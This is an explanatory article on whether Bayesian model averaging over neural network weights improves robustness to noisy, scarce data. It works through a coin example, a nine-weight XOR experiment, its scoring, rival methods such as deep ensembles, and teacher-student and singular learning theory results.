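# Does averaging over a neural network's weights make it more robust to noise when data are scarce?

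## What it means to average over a network's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function fit a set of examples. It usually ends with one setting of the weights, which the network uses for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead averages the predictions of all possible settings, and settings count for more the better they agree with the training data and with assumptions fixed beforehand. The method dates from the early 1990s. Its supporters hold that when the training data are few and contain errors, the average is less affected than a prediction from a single setting.

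A very small network, with one input $x$ and two hidden units, has the form

$$f(x,w)=b+v_1\tanh(a_1x+c_1)+v_2\tanh(a_2x+c_2).$$

The seven numbers $a_1,a_2,c_1,c_2,v_1,v_2,b$ make up the weight setting $w$. Since tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, this network adds two S-shaped curves. The weights determine where each one rises, how steeply and how far. A network that classifies instead of predicting a quantity passes its output through another S-shaped curve, which runs from 0 to 1, to give the probability of a class. Larger networks repeat this pattern with more inputs, units and layers, and can have tens of millions of weights.

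### From one best fit to an average

Comparing weight settings requires a rule for how probable the data are under each of them. Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, an early paper on the subject, assumes that each observed target $y$ equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of a target is then proportional to $\exp(-(y-f(x,w))^2/2\sigma^2)$. In classification, it is simply the probability that the network assigns to the recorded class. Multiplying over the $n$ training cases gives the likelihood of the weights:

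$$p(D\mid w)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

The maximum-likelihood solution is the setting that makes this product largest:

$$\hat w_{\text{ML}}=\arg\max_w\,p(D\mid w).$$

When the network predicts a quantity with Gaussian noise, that setting minimises the squared error on the training data. When it predicts classes, that setting minimises the total log loss, where log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the observed outcome. Neal objects that this procedure often overfits, meaning that the network reproduces the noise in its examples along with the regularities.

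The Bayesian treatment adds a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over weights assumed before seeing any data. A common choice gives every weight a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with some standard deviation $\alpha$. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

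The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. It makes the posterior add up to one.

One can still pick a single setting from the posterior, the one where its density is highest. This is the MAP solution, short for maximum a posteriori:

$$\hat w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_w\,\big[\log p(D\mid w)+\log p(w)\big].$$

With the Gaussian prior, the second term equals $-|w|^2/2\alpha^2$ plus a constant. This is the penalty on large weights known as weight decay, so much ordinary training already amounts to a MAP fit. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, still calls the procedure "not at all Bayesian" because it relies on a single setting of the weights.

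What Wilson regards as distinctively Bayesian is marginalisation, which means integrating over all weight settings instead of choosing one. The resulting prediction is the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

A region's contribution to the integral depends on its volume as well as its posterior density. A narrow spike in the posterior may contain the MAP solution but contribute little to the average, while a lower, much broader region contributes most of it. Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a neural network, so software approximates it by averaging the predictions from a finite number of sampled weight settings. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100 samples.

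### Three heads in three tosses

A coin gives a simple example of the difference. The model has a single weight $\theta$, the probability of heads, and in this example three tosses give three heads. *Binomial and multinomial distributions* (Murphy, 2006) uses the opposite case, three tails, to illustrate overfitting.

The likelihood is $\theta^3$, which is largest at $\theta=1$, so the maximum-likelihood solution gives tails a probability of 0. If the fourth toss lands tails, the log loss is $-\log 0$, which is infinite. The expected log loss is therefore also infinite if the coin has any chance of landing tails.

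Now take a uniform prior, under which every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. The evidence is $\int_0^1\theta^3\,d\theta=1/4$, so the posterior density is $4\theta^3$. Averaging the probability of heads over the posterior gives

$$p(\text{heads}\mid D)=\int_0^1\theta\cdot4\theta^3\,d\theta=\frac45.$$

Tails still has a probability of 1/5, so a tail on the fourth toss gives a log loss of $\log 5\approx1.61$, using natural logarithms. Under the same uniform prior, the posterior still peaks at $\theta=1$, so the MAP forecast is the same as the maximum-likelihood forecast and all of the improvement comes from averaging.

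A different prior changes the comparison. Suppose the prior density is $6\theta(1-\theta)$, which favours nearly fair coins. The posterior is then proportional to $\theta^4(1-\theta)$, which peaks at $\theta=4/5$, so the MAP solution equals the posterior average under a uniform prior.

| Forecast after three heads | P(tails) | Log loss if heads | Log loss if tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 | infinite |
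| MAP, uniform prior | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| Average, uniform prior | 1/5 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| MAP, prior favouring fair coins | 1/5 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| Average, prior favouring fair coins | 2/7 | 0.34 | 1.25 |

None of these forecasts is good if the coin is fair. A forecast of 4/5 then has an expected log loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for someone who knows the coin is fair. Averaging has removed a catastrophic error, but it doesn't add the information that more tosses would give.

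The difference between the methods shrinks as the number of tosses grows. After 3 heads and 7 tails, Murphy's formulas give a probability of heads of 0.30 by maximum likelihood and 0.33 by averaging over a uniform prior. Averaging over a stronger prior, equivalent to 20 imagined tosses with half of them heads, gives 0.43. After 300 heads and 700 tails, all three estimates are within half a percentage point of 0.30. According to course notes from the University of Toronto, the methods tend to agree when data are plentiful and can differ greatly when data are scarce.

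### What carries over to a network

Much as in the coin example, a classifier fitted in the usual way is often too certain, giving its preferred class a probability well above the frequency with which that class is correct. Wilson attributes this to treating the weights as settled by a finite dataset. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, had already argued that a classifier's output should come from marginalising over the posterior. MacKay's approximation to the integral made the outputs of the most probable classifier less extreme and improved its performance. As with the coin, the posterior contracts as data accumulate, and in Wilson's account the average converges to the maximum-likelihood solution.

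Averaging can help a network more than a coin, because the average of several network functions may be one that no single setting of the weights can produce. For the coin, averaging over $\theta$ only gives another value of $\theta$, so some single coin makes the same forecast as the average. That is why a well-chosen prior let the MAP solution match it. For a network, suppose a classifier with one input has an output that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and the data leave two thresholds equally plausible, $x=0$ and $x=2$. The average output is 0 below the first threshold, one half between the two and 1 above the second. No single threshold produces that middle step. *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yallup, Handley and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a nine-weight network trained on noisy data, where no single weight setting can produce the average's decision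 boundary. A larger network could produce it, so the advantage holds only for a network of fixed size.

The gain depends on plausible settings making different predictions, but many settings of a network compute the same function. In the seven-weight network above, exchanging the two hidden units leaves the function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of $a_1$, $c_1$ and $v_1$ together. Each distinct function therefore generally has eight equivalent settings, which can appear as eight separate modes, or regions of high posterior density. Averaging over these equivalent settings gives the same predictions as using any one of them.

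The prior also becomes harder to interpret. A uniform distribution over $\theta$ is easy to understand as a belief about coins, but understanding a Gaussian distribution over weights requires working out which functions it makes likely, which depends on the network's architecture. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* that this induced distribution over functions is what governs performance on new cases. The choice of prior matters most when data are scarce, as the coin's shift from 0.33 to 0.43 indicates.

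### Uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data

Predictions can have both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and averaging over weights directly addresses only the epistemic part, which is uncertainty about which weight setting is right. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter that would remain even for someone who knew the true process. *JUCAL* (2026) gives label noise and overlap between classes as examples of aleatoric uncertainty, which more data of the same kind would not reduce.

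For the coin, we can separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty exactly. If we measure uncertainty by entropy (expected log loss), the total is the entropy of the averaged forecast, the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual coins, and the epistemic part is the difference. With a uniform prior, the total after three heads is 0.50, of which 0.42 is aleatoric and 0.08 epistemic. After 300 heads and 700 tails, the epistemic part is about 0.0005, while the aleatoric part is 0.61 and will stay near that value with more flips.

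Neal trained a network with 16 hidden units on 200 noisy observations of a simulated robot arm, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 in each of two coordinates. That noise alone contributes about $2\times0.05^2=0.0050$ to the squared error on new cases, whatever the weights. The average over 250 sampled networks had a test error of 0.00559, slightly lower than any Neal obtained by conventional training. About nine tenths of that error was therefore due to noise.

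The border between the two parts depends on the chosen class of models, since a richer model can explain some of what a simpler one treats as random (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). More data shrink the epistemic part when they bear on the prediction in question, but other data may not. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training input comes from one region, where the labels are coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in a second region. Data from the first region give no information about the second, however many are collected, but a single observation from the second region reveals its label.

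Noise in a training set also has the indirect effect of obscuring which weights are right. A larger $\sigma$ flattens the likelihood and broadens the posterior. More data can narrow the posterior again, although they cannot reduce the noise in the next label.

Errors can enter through the recorded targets or the recorded inputs, and for inputs it matters whether they enter before or after training:

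- Label noise is error in the targets, such as a flipped class or a mismeasured quantity. Wilson and Izmailov created it deliberately by reshuffling 20% of the labels in an image dataset. The likelihood has a natural place for such errors, and Neal's $\sigma$ already occupies it for quantities. The standard likelihood for classes has no separate term for mislabelling, so a wrong label incurs a heavy log loss under a confident network and pushes the fit towards reproducing the mistake.
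- Input noise in training is error in the recorded $x$. Yallup and colleagues added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 to the positions of their training points. The formulas above take every recorded input as exact. Neither the single fit nor the average corrects for the error unless someone adds a model of it.
- Input noise at test time reaches a network after training, as when a blurred photograph goes to a classifier that learned from sharp ones. Wilson and Izmailov tested 16 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity. Such noise leaves the posterior as it was, and averaging can alter the prediction only where plausible settings disagree about the corrupted input.

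### How few data are few

Whether data are scarce depends on the size of the model and the level of the noise as well as the number of examples. The relation is simplest in linear regression. When least squares fits $p$ weights to $n$ cases with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the model is correct, estimation error adds $p\sigma^2/n$ on average to the squared error at the training inputs. Tripling the standard deviation of the noise therefore multiplies this added error by nine, as would discarding eight ninths of the data.

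For networks this ratio is only a rough guide. Wilson and Izmailov call parameter counting a poor proxy for how well a model generalises to new cases, because generalisation depends on the distribution over functions that the weights and architecture produce together. Yallup and colleagues had 220 points for nine weights, a generous ratio given that modern networks often have far more weights than examples. Their dataset counts as scarce mainly because the noise is heavy and the points are unevenly spread.

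### The two claims

The first of two conclusions that Yallup and colleagues draw from their experiment is that the Bayesian model average generalises better than the single best fit when training data are few and noisy. Neal had said much the same thirty years earlier, blaming overfitting on the attempt to find one "optimal" weight vector. The strength of this claim depends on which single fit the average is compared with. Yallup and colleagues used a uniform prior, which makes the MAP and maximum-likelihood solutions the same, and the coin example shows how much a better prior can improve a MAP fit without any averaging.

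Their second conclusion concerns the common criticism that neural networks are "data hungry". They accept that a much larger training set would resolve most of the difficulty in their example, but they call this an ad hoc requirement. On this view, networks need so much data partly because of how people fit them. Neal's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, offers some support. Large networks with suitable priors gave good results on small datasets, and Neal concluded that having little data need not mean using a simple network.

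The second claim is stronger than the first. If averaging lowered the error only as much as 10% more data would, the first claim would be true, but the objection that neural networks need too much data would be almost as strong as before.

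## The experiment behind the claim, a nine-weight network on noisy data

Yallup and colleagues drew both conclusions from one small experiment, in which they fitted a nine-weight network to 220 noisy points. With so few weights, software can find the important regions of the posterior and compare each with the full average. The experiment therefore shows in some detail how averaging can help a network, but it is weak evidence of how often averaging helps.

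### The task

The network had to learn exclusive or (XOR), a standard test problem because no single straight line separates its two classes. The data form four clusters. Those centred at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ belong to one class, and those centred at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ belong to the other.

Yallup and colleagues placed 30, 100, 10 and 80 training points around the four centres and added Gaussian noise of variance 0.5 to each coordinate. Every point kept the label of the centre it came from. The network is a classifier of the same form as the earlier seven-weight example, with a second input:

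$$f(x,w)=b+v_1\,s(a_{11}x_1+a_{12}x_2+c_1)+v_2\,s(a_{21}x_1+a_{22}x_2+c_2).$$

Here $s$ is an S-shaped curve, and each of the nine weights has a uniform prior between −5 and 5. Yallup and colleagues explored the posterior with nested sampling, an algorithm that estimates the evidence while it collects samples.

### Wrong labels without any flipping

Nobody flipped a label in this dataset, but the noise had a similar effect. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.5}\approx0.71$, so a coordinate centred on 1 comes out negative with probability $\Phi(-1/0.71)\approx0.079$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A point lands in a quadrant of the other class when exactly one of its coordinates changes sign, which has probability

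$$2\times0.079\times0.921\approx0.145.$$

If both coordinates change sign, the point lands in the opposite quadrant, which belongs to the same class. On average, about 32 of the 220 training points therefore lie in a quadrant that belongs to the other class.

The cluster of ten points suffers most from this. About 8.5 of its points stay in their own quadrant. The two neighbouring clusters both belong to the other class and contain at least 110 points between them, and each loses about 7% of its points to this quadrant. The quadrant should therefore receive between 8 and 13 points of the wrong class, depending on which clusters are the neighbours. A network that fits these training points closely has little basis for classifying the quadrant correctly.

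Errors concentrate near the axes here, whereas random flipping would have made them equally common everywhere. If the four clusters were equally large, a point observed at $(1,1)$ would belong to the other class 3.5% of the time, and a point on an axis half the time. New points with the same noise would overlap in the same way, so no classifier could get more than 85.5% of them right. This overlap is aleatoric uncertainty. A good result on this task is evidence about learning from overlapping classes, but only indirect evidence about flipped labels or photographs that become blurred after training.

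### Fourteen modes but only two functions

Nested sampling found 14 prominent modes in the posterior, most of them duplicates. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) defines a weight-space symmetry as a transformation $T$ of the weights that leaves the output unchanged for every input, so that $f(x,T(w))=f(x,w)$.

The swaps and sign flips described for the seven-weight network are symmetries of this kind. Swapping works because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, and flipping works because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. The logistic curve $s$ satisfies $s(-z)=1-s(z)$ instead, so the flip must also add the old outgoing weight $v$ to the output bias $b$.

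The $M$ hidden units in a single layer can be ordered in $M!$ ways and their signs chosen in $2^M$ ways, which gives $2^M M!$ equivalent settings of the network, or eight when there are two units. For 128 tanh units, *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues, 2023) gives the number as about $1.31\times10^{254}$.

Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, confirmed that the seven-weight tanh network has eight modes, using data generated from the network itself. When they fixed the biases at their true values and inferred only the other four weights, two modes remained. The two hidden units could still be swapped because their biases had the same true value, but flipping a unit's sign would have required reversing its fixed bias.

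Duplicates make sampling harder. Wiese and colleagues show that leaving them out does not change the average if the prior gives every copy the same density. A uniform prior centred on zero meets this condition for swaps and tanh flips, but it can fail for logistic flips because the shifted bias may fall outside the prior's limits.

Yallup and colleagues therefore constrained the prior to remove the duplicates. Requiring $v_1>v_2>0$, for example, would fix the sign of each unit and the order of the two, leaving one copy in eight. Under their constrained prior, the 14 prominent modes became two, Mode 1 and Mode 2. Eight copies of each would make 16, but a sampler can miss or merge small modes. The two remaining modes make different predictions, so neither is a duplicate of the other.

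The number of modes in a posterior, not counting duplicates, depends on the data and on the network's capacity. In the simulation by Egéa and colleagues, the eight modes match the copies of a single solution. Wiese and colleagues removed the duplicates from the posterior of a three-unit network and found one mode on one synthetic dataset and three on another. They attribute the three modes to the network's restricted capacity. The nine-weight network is also too small for its task, which matters for the result.

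### Why two solutions compete

A hidden unit's output varies along only one direction in the plane. If both units share that direction, the network's output can rise and then fall along it, which marks out a band. A diagonal band through $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ can contain the same-sign class, with the opposite-sign class on either side, or a band through $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ can contain the opposite-sign class. Either band classifies all four centres correctly. The two bands give different classifications around the origin, where they overlap, and far out along the axes, which lie outside both.

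For clusters of equal size, the best possible boundary is the two axes, which cross at the origin. No nine-weight network can produce this boundary. If both units respond along the same direction, the boundary consists of parallel lines. If they respond along different directions, the output changes steadily along each direction, and the boundary is one unbroken curve that never crosses itself.

An average of two such networks can draw the crossing boundary exactly. Suppose that the network with the first band gives the same-sign class a probability $q(|x_1-x_2|)$, which falls steadily with distance from the middle of the band. The mirror-image network then gives that class a probability $1-q(|x_1+x_2|)$. With equal weights, the average is

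$$\tfrac12\big[\,q(|x_1-x_2|)+1-q(|x_1+x_2|)\,\big].$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $|x_1-x_2|<|x_1+x_2|$, or equivalently when $x_1x_2>0$, so the average assigns every quadrant to the right class. With equal clusters and noise of variance 0.5, the best parallel-sided diagonal band classifies 78.3% of new points correctly. The average of two bands classifies 85.5% correctly, the highest rate any classifier could achieve.

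In the actual experiment the clusters were unequal, so the two modes were not necessarily mirror images and may not have contributed equally to the average. They may still have been distorted versions of the two bands, which would explain why their average has a boundary that no single setting of the network's weights can produce.

### How the evidence weights the modes

The maximum-likelihood solution lies in Mode 1, which fits the noisy training set best. On the test set, however, Mode 2 scored best, followed by the full solution, which combines both modes, and then Mode 1.

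To combine the modes, one calculates the evidence separately for each region of weight space:

$$Z_k=\int_{\text{mode }k}p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

If $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the average prediction of the networks in mode $k$, the full prediction is

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\frac{Z_1}{Z_1+Z_2}\,p_1(y\mid x)+\frac{Z_2}{Z_1+Z_2}\,p_2(y\mid x).$$

The evidence rewards a good fit but also rewards a mode for occupying a large share of the prior. The two effects separate exactly:

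$$\log Z_k=\langle\log L\rangle_k-D_k.$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the training data averaged over the posterior samples in mode $k$. The term $D_k$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the data have narrowed the prior to reach that mode. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mode 1 fits better by 2 units of log-likelihood but fills only a tenth of the volume that Mode 2 fills. The smaller volume lowers Mode 1's log weight by $\log 10\approx2.3$ units relative to Mode 2's, so the weights would be 0.43 for Mode 1 and 0.57 for Mode 2. An optimiser that maximises only the likelihood would return Mode 1.

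The evidence depends only on the training data and the prior, so it does not necessarily favour the solution that does best on new cases. *Compromise-free Bayesian neural networks* (2020), an earlier study from the same research group, used networks with up to 156 weights on a dataset of Boston house prices. It concluded that the evidence can indicate performance on new data, and that when it doesn't, the model needs improvement. The second point could apply to the XOR network, which cannot represent the best boundary.

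Later results on larger networks show similar mismatches between the evidence and test performance. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) compared two kinds of hidden unit, tanh and ReLU (which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise), in networks of 528 to 1,280 weights. On sonar data, the evidence was about 200 times higher for tanh, but ReLU had the lower test log loss, 0.444 against 0.458. On red wine data, the evidence was vastly higher for ReLU, but tanh had the lower test loss, 0.909 against 0.930. The unit with the higher evidence had the higher test loss on three of the five datasets, although on one of them the difference in loss was within the variation between runs.

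### What the plotted score measures

The ranking of the two modes and the full solution depends on a score that Yallup and colleagues write as $\langle\log L\rangle$. The angle brackets denote a mean over posterior samples, so on this reading the log-likelihood is computed for each sampled network separately and then averaged. The score therefore describes a typical single network drawn from the posterior, not the averaged prediction.

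This has an awkward consequence. If Mode 1 receives weight $\pi_1$ and Mode 2 receives $\pi_2=1-\pi_1$, the score of the full solution is

$$\langle\log L\rangle_{\text{full}}=\pi_1\langle\log L\rangle_1+\pi_2\langle\log L\rangle_2,$$

which must lie between the scores of the two modes. Once Mode 2 had beaten Mode 1 on the test set, the full solution was bound to beat Mode 1 as well, and also bound to lose to Mode 2. The reported ranking would have been the same if combining the predictions had brought no benefit whatever.

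The Bayesian model average combines the probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards. Jensen's inequality guarantees that this gives a score at least as high:

$$\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_i)\Big)\;\ge\;\frac1S\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log p(y\mid x,w_i).$$

The difference can be large when the modes make mistakes on different cases. In the invented example below, the two modes have equal weight, and each assigns high probability to the correct class on only one of two test points.

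| Prediction | P(correct class), point A | P(correct class), point B | Mean log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Mode 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Average of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.51 |

A plot of $\langle\log L\rangle$ would give all three the same score, equivalent to a log loss of 0.65, so it would not show the advantage of averaging. When scoring predictions, Wiese and colleagues take the average before the logarithm, and so does Yallup in the 2026 work.

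The plotted ranking thus understates the case for averaging and also fails to establish it. The correct score for the full solution would be at least as high as the plotted one and might exceed that of Mode 2, but averaging within each mode would raise the modes' scores too. The plotted score for Mode 1 is also not the score of the maximum-likelihood solution, which is a single point in that mode and could do better or worse on the test set than the networks around it. A direct test of the claim would compare the log loss of the averaged prediction with that of the one optimised network.

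### Other sample sizes and other noise levels

Yallup and colleagues used one dataset and one architecture. They did not vary the number of points or the amount of noise, so their results cannot separate the effect of having few data from the effects of noisy inputs and very unequal clusters. Testing the claim requires varying these conditions, because the claim is about how they change the value of averaging.

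Testing a range of sample sizes would have been especially informative because the weights of the two modes depend on the number of points. As data accumulate, even a small difference in fit per point adds up to a large difference in log evidence, and almost all the weight moves to one mode. The average then no longer benefits from combining two functions, even though neither function can represent the best boundary. In this example, the advantage over a single fit should be largest when data are limited, which agrees with the first claim. We don't know how many points it takes for the advantage to disappear.

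The closest thing to a repeat of this experiment is in *Challenges in Markov chain Monte Carlo for Bayesian neural networks*, by Papamarkou, Hinkle and colleagues (2019). They trained a network that also had nine weights and logistic units on 500 points from a different noisy XOR, with 125 points for each of the four centres. The noise was uniform and too small to move any point across the line between neighbouring clusters, so perfect classification was possible, at least for a large enough network.

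The averages nevertheless did poorly when the sampling was incomplete. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a method that uses gradients to draw weight settings from the posterior, had a mean accuracy of 74.8% over ten separate runs. A method that let ten runs exchange positions in weight space reached 87.6%. Papamarkou and colleagues saw runs stuck in mirror-image modes, but these modes make identical predictions, so they cannot explain the low accuracy. They also show two HMC runs that had each learned a different half of the correct pattern and remained unsure about the rest, so these runs must have settled on different functions. This supports one of Yallup and colleagues' points, that an average can be poor if it misses a genuine mode.

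The same study doesn't settle whether averaging beats a single fit. Papamarkou and colleagues also trained single networks by gradient descent, but kept only those with more than 85% accuracy on the test set. Some of these networks match the better samplers, but because they were selected on the test set, their accuracy doesn't show how well an ordinary fit would do.

### The missing rivals

The XOR experiment compares the average with a weak baseline. With a uniform prior, the single best fit has no penalty on large weights, so it can follow the misplaced points. Most practitioners would add weight decay and choose its strength on held-out data. They might also choose a larger network. Four hidden units, or 17 weights, are enough to represent both diagonal bands and draw the crossing boundary with one setting of the weights.

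Yallup and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that a larger model with regularisation, or equivalently a non-flat prior, might produce something closer to a single solution, but see little reason to think it would consistently favour a particular one. They also expect larger networks to have more competing solutions. However, Wiese and colleagues attribute three modes to restricted capacity, which suggests that larger networks may have fewer competing solutions, at least when the networks are very small. Running the 17-weight network on the same 220 points would have been an easy way to test this.

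A deep ensemble, which averages several networks trained separately from different random starts, is an even stronger rival. On XOR, different starts could lead to both genuine modes. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in benchmarks. The review repeats a common explanation that popular approximations to the posterior cover only one mode. Full marginalisation avoids that defect, so the benchmarks do not refute Yallup and colleagues, but they make an ensemble the obvious comparison.

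Yallup and colleagues reject ensembles because an optimiser's chance of ending in a particular mode need not match that mode's share of the posterior. An ensemble would almost certainly combine the two solutions in the wrong proportions. This is a sound argument about how well an ensemble approximates the posterior, but it doesn't show that the ensemble predicts worse. Moving weight from Mode 1 to Mode 2 would have improved their own test score, so the exact Bayesian proportions were not the best for that test set.

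Getting the proportions of the modes exactly right also seems to have mattered little in Yallup's later work. On all five datasets, test log losses were within 0.002 of each other for two samplers that estimate the evidence and a set of 1,000 HMC chains, which aren't guaranteed to visit modes in the right proportions. The networks were larger and the tasks different, and separate modes may have been less important there than in XOR.

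Wiese and colleagues compared posterior averaging with deep ensembles on networks almost as small as the XOR one. With a three-unit network, their average gave the test data a higher mean log probability than a ten-member ensemble on all nine regression datasets. On the dataset with three genuine modes, the average scored 0.79 and the ensemble 0.56. Their results for a larger network are harder to trust. The ensemble's scores there fell between −1.99 and −2.20 on every dataset, which suggests a poor estimate of the noise level more than a general weakness of ensembles.

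## When averaging should beat the single best fit

Averaging could help on the XOR task because two plausible solutions made different mistakes. A similar gain is more likely elsewhere if the likelihood describes how errors entered the data, the prior gives reasonable probability to functions like the true one, and the data leave open several weight settings whose predictions differ. The gain also depends on the score used, because an average can do well on log loss and badly on squared error. If the prior and likelihood are exactly right, provably no other method has a lower expected log loss than averaging.

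### Why no rival does better on average

Suppose the true weights $w$ are drawn at random from the prior, and the training data $D$ and a new target $y$ at input $x$ both follow the likelihood given $w$. Assume also that the inputs by themselves carry no information about $w$. Let $q(y\mid x,D)$ be any alternative prediction computed from the data, such as that of a MAP network or an ensemble.

Given $D$, the true weights follow the posterior, so the new target follows the Bayesian model average $p(y\mid x,D)$. The rival's expected log loss minus that of the average is

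$$\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x,D)}{q(y\mid x,D)}\right]=\mathbb E_{D,x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,D)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,D)\big)\Big]\ge 0.$$

Another prediction's excess loss over the average is exactly its expected Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the average. This divergence is never negative, since Jensen's inequality gives $-\sum_y p\log(q/p)\ge-\log\sum_y q=0$, and it is zero only when the two predictions agree.

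The proof concerns expected loss over truths drawn from the prior, so another forecast can still do better on a particular task. For example, if a fair coin lands heads three times, a constant forecast of one half is better than the average's forecast of 4/5. But if the coin's probability of heads is drawn from a uniform prior, then after three heads the constant forecast has an expected log loss of 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the average.

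The same reasoning applies to other scores. For squared error, the best prediction is the mean of the averaged distribution, and for accuracy it is that distribution's most probable class. The proof also holds for any number of examples. Sample size and noise affect only how far another method's prediction is likely to be from the averaged one.

### How large the gain is in a regular model

A model is regular if different weight settings always give different predictions and the data are informative about every direction in weight space. With enough data, the posterior of a regular model is close to a Gaussian centred near the truth. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives the same leading-order result for maximum likelihood, MAP and the Bayesian average: the expected log loss is $d/2n$ higher than it would be if the true process were known, where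 $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of examples. The methods therefore differ mainly when $n$ is not much larger than $d$.

Statistical physics offers a way to calculate the difference exactly. In a teacher-student problem, one network, the teacher, generates the data, and a second network of the same form learns from them. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, describes the mathematics that statistical physics and learning share. Raising the likelihood to a power $\beta$, which acts as an inverse temperature, gives Bayesian prediction at $\beta=1$ and maximum likelihood at $\beta=\infty$. When the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, exact results are available in the limit where the numbers of weights and examples grow together.

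Take such a linear teacher with weights drawn from a Gaussian prior of variance $1/d$, independent standard Gaussian inputs and known noise variance $\sigma^2$. The teacher's noise-free output then has variance 1. Let $v$ be the mean squared error of the Bayesian student's estimate of that output. When the student estimates any one weight, its errors in the others act as extra noise of variance $v$. Each weight therefore has a prior precision of $d$ and gains $n/(\sigma^2+v)$ from the data. Adding up the remaining variance of all $d$ weights gives

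$$v=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{n/d}{\sigma^2+v}}.$$

The MAP solution has the same mean prediction as the average because the posterior is Gaussian. The MAP forecast allows only for the noise variance $\sigma^2$, while the averaged forecast has variance $\sigma^2+v$. The excess log loss is $v/2\sigma^2$ for MAP and $\tfrac12\log(1+v/\sigma^2)$ for the average. Maximum likelihood ignores the prior, and its excess log loss is $\tfrac12/(n/d-1)$ when $n>d$. The table also includes an average that starts from a flat prior.

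| Examples per weight | Noise variance | Maximum likelihood | Average, flat prior | MAP, correct prior | Average, correct prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 5.00 | 1.20 | 0.296 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.207 | 0.173 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

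Averaging helps more when data are scarce, as its supporters expect. At 1.1 examples per weight, maximum likelihood is more than twenty times as far from the ideal as the average is, but at 100 examples per weight the two are almost equal.

With two examples per weight, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 4 increases the average's advantage over maximum likelihood from 0.23 to 0.42 but reduces its advantage over MAP from 0.085 to 0.007. The student's uncertainty about the teacher's output cannot exceed the prior variance of 1, so under heavy noise it adds little to the width of the forecast. Most of the protection against noise here comes from the prior, which weight decay provides without any averaging.

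For a linear model, the remaining gap between averaging and MAP is only in the width of the forecast. The two methods have equal squared error, and increasing the variance of the MAP forecast from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2+v$ reproduces the average exactly. Averaging therefore lacks the benefit it had on XOR, where the average was a function that no single setting of the weights could produce.

### Why networks can gain more

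Networks with hidden layers are singular, meaning they break the conditions for a regular model. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives two ways this can happen. Several weight settings may minimise the error on new cases, or the error surface may be flat to second order in some direction at a minimum.

The seven-weight network introduced at the start can do both. If the true function needs only one hidden unit, the network can represent it with $v_2=0$. The weights $a_2$ and $c_2$ then have no effect, so a whole plane of settings gives the same function. Unlike this plane, the eight isolated copies made by swaps and sign flips multiply the volume of good settings by eight without changing how that volume shrinks as the required accuracy rises.

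Watanabe's singular learning theory measures that shrinkage. Let $K(w)$ be the divergence between the true process and the network with weights $w$. For small $\varepsilon$, the prior probability that $K(w)<\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold. In a regular model, the good settings fill an ellipsoid whose radius is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ directions, so $\lambda=d/2$.

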